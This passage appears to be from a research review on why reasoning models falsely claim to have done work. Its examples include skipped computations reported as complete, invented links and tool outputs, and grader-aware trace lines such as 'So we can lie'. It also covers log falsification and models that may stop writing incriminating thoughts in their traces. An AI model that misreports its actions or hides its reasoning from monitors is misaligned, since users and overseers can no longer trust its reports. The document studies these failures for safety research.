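The statement about retrieval was true and the falsehood appeared in the answer, which is nearly the reverse of a trace habit. It looks like learned bluffing, but binary grading against an answer key would give no credit for a fake link. A grader that judges how good a reply looks and can't open the links would give it credit. If o1's training included such a grader, that would explain the plan, though OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

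Halstead and Westover found a similar pattern in a model's false claims about what it had done. In a blog post, they describe asking o3-mini to work through a short program that finds the factors of 6,340,427 and to skip no steps. Doing this properly takes up to about 2,500 trial divisions. The model made a few quick checks and wrongly concluded that the number was prime. In their example, the model acknowledged in its summarized reasoning trace that it had skipped steps, but told the user that it had skipped none.

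Their explanation is that OpenAI trained these models partly with a grader that couldn't see the reasoning trace. A model that took a shortcut could admit it and lose points for ignoring the instructions, or claim to have followed them and keep the points. The grader couldn't detect the lie as long as the shortcut gave the same result as the full procedure. This would give the model an incentive to lie about its work however the grader scored "I don't know".

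To test this, Halstead and Westover ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on o1 and o1-preview. They believed that o1-preview had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning. In their table, o1-preview made a false claim in 61 of 151 runs and admitted the shortcut in 60, while o1 made a false claim in 123 of 150 runs and admitted the shortcut in 3. Their text gives much lower rates, 6.7% and 27%. The gap between the models is large, but Halstead and Westover acknowledge that the models' training may also differ in other ways.

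Another of their results is less convincing. When they removed a code comment implying that the number was prime, o3-mini lied less, which they took as a sign that it lies when it is confident of the result. But the change didn't reduce lying in the other models, and false claims rose from 12 to 15 out of 30 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1.

They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that a request to do thousands of divisions by hand is so absurd that a model might take it as an invitation to pretend.

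### Reasoning about the grade

Some traces mention grading explicitly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes models reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored as well as about the task itself. Such reasoning became more common while o3 was learning to solve harder problems, before any safety training. It also increased in a test where trace length barely changed, so longer traces don't explain the increase.

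In one test, a model fills in a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. In one trace, the model noted that the board couldn't check the copy and continued, "So we can lie". In another trace, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Handing over an altered copy misreports what the model did, so it comes close to a false claim of action. In a different test, which tempts models to falsify logs, a model speculated in its trace that a language model might be scoring the response for believability.

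These excerpts are evidence that rewards play some part in dishonest reports, but they don't specifically support the guessing-incentive explanation. In them, the models reason about what a grader can detect or would approve of, not about whether to guess or abstain.

The excerpts also don't show that thinking about the grade causes the lying. In the survey test, o3 reasoned about rewards more as training went on, but its rate of misconduct did not change significantly overall. OpenAI chose the excerpts from artificial tests. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, it confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is stronger evidence of a causal link, because it changed what a model believed about its grader and the model's honesty changed with it.

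### Claims that earn nothing

Some falsehoods don't seem to gain the model anything. One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. Users are unlikely to believe this, and any who did would presumably have preferred the faster reading.

One reading is that the model is improvising a human character. A chatbot continues a transcript in which a user talks to an assistant, and it learned how assistants talk mostly from text by and about people. A human assistant given a pile of documents might truthfully say that they spent a weekend on them. If training hasn't established how the AI assistant spends its time, the model says what a person would say. The same process could have produced o3's claims about a laptop, phone calls to the café and private chats about Fulbright grants.

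Neither main explanation accounts for this behaviour well. Binary grading gives no credit for claiming a weekend's work, and the model could make up that claim in its reply without having written anything false in its trace. The behaviour might survive training because the text is unscored, but that doesn't explain where it comes from.

Improvisation does not easily explain why Transluce found more false claims of running code in OpenAI's reasoning models than in OpenAI's other models, since ordinary chatbots learned from much the same human text. Perhaps heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics and code makes models partly forget earlier training in how an assistant should present itself, but nobody has tested whether this causes the false claims.

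Such claims may also have been rewarded in training. A language model grading for thoroughness might give a higher score to a reply that claims a weekend's work, even if no user would be impressed. Researchers could test this by having graders score pairs of replies that are identical except for the false claim. If the claim made no difference to the scores, improvisation would seem more likely.

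### Invented tool results in traces and answers

Agents leave a record of the tools they used, so researchers can check their claims against it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing faults in cloud systems, has an error category for pretended tool output. In its example, a model writes in its reasoning trace that it can't call its tools and will assume that the log shows a refused connection. The trace states this assumption openly, but the model fabricates evidence in its final answer, where it treats the assumed log entry as something it observed.

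*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports how often 13 models fabricated tool use, as a share of the runs that the study classed as semantically wrong. The rates ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. They are based on the agents' transcripts, not on private reasoning traces.

Much of the fabrication depended on the software around the model. In 462 of 469 such runs by commercial models in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained whatever result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A model can therefore report an invented result because it wrote its answer before the tool ran, without having learned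 to bluff.

Other tests cover only answers. *ToolHACE* (2026) is a dataset for training and testing programs that check an agent's final answer against its tools' output and mark unsupported passages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company also tests whether its models claim to have tools they were not given. Yin and colleagues' rates of invented tool use also cover replies. A proper test of the trace-habit explanation would count invented results in both the trace and the answer of the same responses, before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning.

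### Does the trace cause the answer?

Even if that test showed the same falsehood in a trace and its answer, the model might have put the falsehood in the answer anyway. To find out, a researcher has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

Li, Ren and colleagues tested whether Chem-R's answers depend on the functional groups named in its traces. They took 669 responses with correct answers and replaced those groups with wrong ones. Only 5.1% of the answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same kind of change in the question instead. Other changes to the trace had larger effects than the wrong functional groups. Replacing a whole trace with one about another molecule changed about 30% of correct answers. Among responses that included a draft of the molecule's structure, changing the draft made 11.4% of the answers wrong, twice as many as changing the functional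 groups did. This suggests that the model used its trace as working space, but that its answers mostly didn't depend on the claims it made there in words.

Models can also recover from false statements. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted invented mathematical facts into the traces of nine open reasoning models and let each one continue. On most problems, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early insertions did more damage. The models often expressed doubt, with phrases like "let me check", before correcting course. However, all nine models had already solved these problems, and a model can redo arithmetic to find an error, whereas more reasoning can't confirm a half-remembered fact such as a birthday.

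False statements sometimes spread by copying. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A time limit stopped a script before it saved its output, but an automatic summary of the session recorded the partial results as finished. A later session, running a different model version, read the summary and treated the results as confirmed. The later model had no reason to doubt the summary, and no reward was involved at that point.

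A researcher could run the equivalent experiment on false claims of action by deleting "I ran the code" from a trace and checking whether the reply still contains the claim. If it did, the sentence in the trace would be an early sign of the falsehood and not its cause.

Traces are also unreliable as accounts of why a model did something, so even a trace that contains a plan to bluff may not show the real cause of the bluff. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares a trace to a defence attorney who builds a case for a conclusion already reached. It cites research in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints in the prompt without a matching increase in how often they disclosed doing so. OpenAI also cautions that the reason o3 misbehaved in the company's tests can't be read directly from its traces.

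The absence of a plan in a trace is no more conclusive. In the log-falsification test, 54.9% of o3's responses late in reinforcement learning included reasoning about grading and oversight, compared with 2.7% in the released model. Misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model became more honest or stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its trace than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, although it also behaved better in most of the company's tests.

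The best test of the trace-habit explanation would be to score a large model's traces during training, but this is unattractive to the companies that could do it. Scoring the traces might remove false statements, but OpenAI warns that training against the trace can also teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still does not train on the model's chain of thought.
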